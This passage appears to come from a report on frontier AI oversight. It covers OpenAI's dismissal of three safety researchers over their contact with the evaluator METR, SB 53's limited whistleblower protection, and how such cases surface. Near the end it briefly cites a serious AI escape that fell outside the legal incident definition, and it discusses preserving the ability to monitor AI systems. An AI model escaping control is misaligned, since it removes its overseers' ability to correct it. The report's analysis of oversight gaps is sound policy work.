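OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not said publicly what they shared.

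The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

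Both accounts may be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send the evaluator something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases to decide between the accounts, and no outsider has published that evidence.

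The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, and published it on 8 October. They wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Employees could have this fear even if OpenAI's account is correct, because those who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it.

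California law probably gives such conversations little protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain disclosures by employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The disclosure must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR is a private nonprofit, so it isn't one of these recipients, even when the developer has invited it in.

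This provision could therefore protect an employee who took a concealed test result to the attorney general, but might not protect one who gave the same result to METR. Routine explanations of test data would not qualify for protection anyway, because the employee may not suspect any danger or violation. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Companies could also agree in writing, before an assessment begins, on what employees may tell the evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling access, information handling and legal protections in advance, which would leave less to the judgment of employees answering questions.

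### How these cases came to light

These three cases can show that particular failures are possible, such as a serious escape that falls outside the legal definition of an incident, but not how common such failures are, because the cases aren't a random sample. Nobody has counted how many of developers' reports an informed outsider would find accurate, or how many incidents outsiders never noticed.

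All three cases became public because someone the company did not control knew something about them. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in its own systems, METR had read Anthropic's private report, and the researchers could speak about their dismissal after leaving OpenAI. If a company leaves an alarming biology score out of its report and no evaluator has access to its records, the public will probably learn about the score only from an employee.

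The way such cases surface can also make open companies look worse than secretive ones. If two developers understated their progress by the same amount, but only one let METR compare its public report with the private version, the public would hear only about that developer's understatement.
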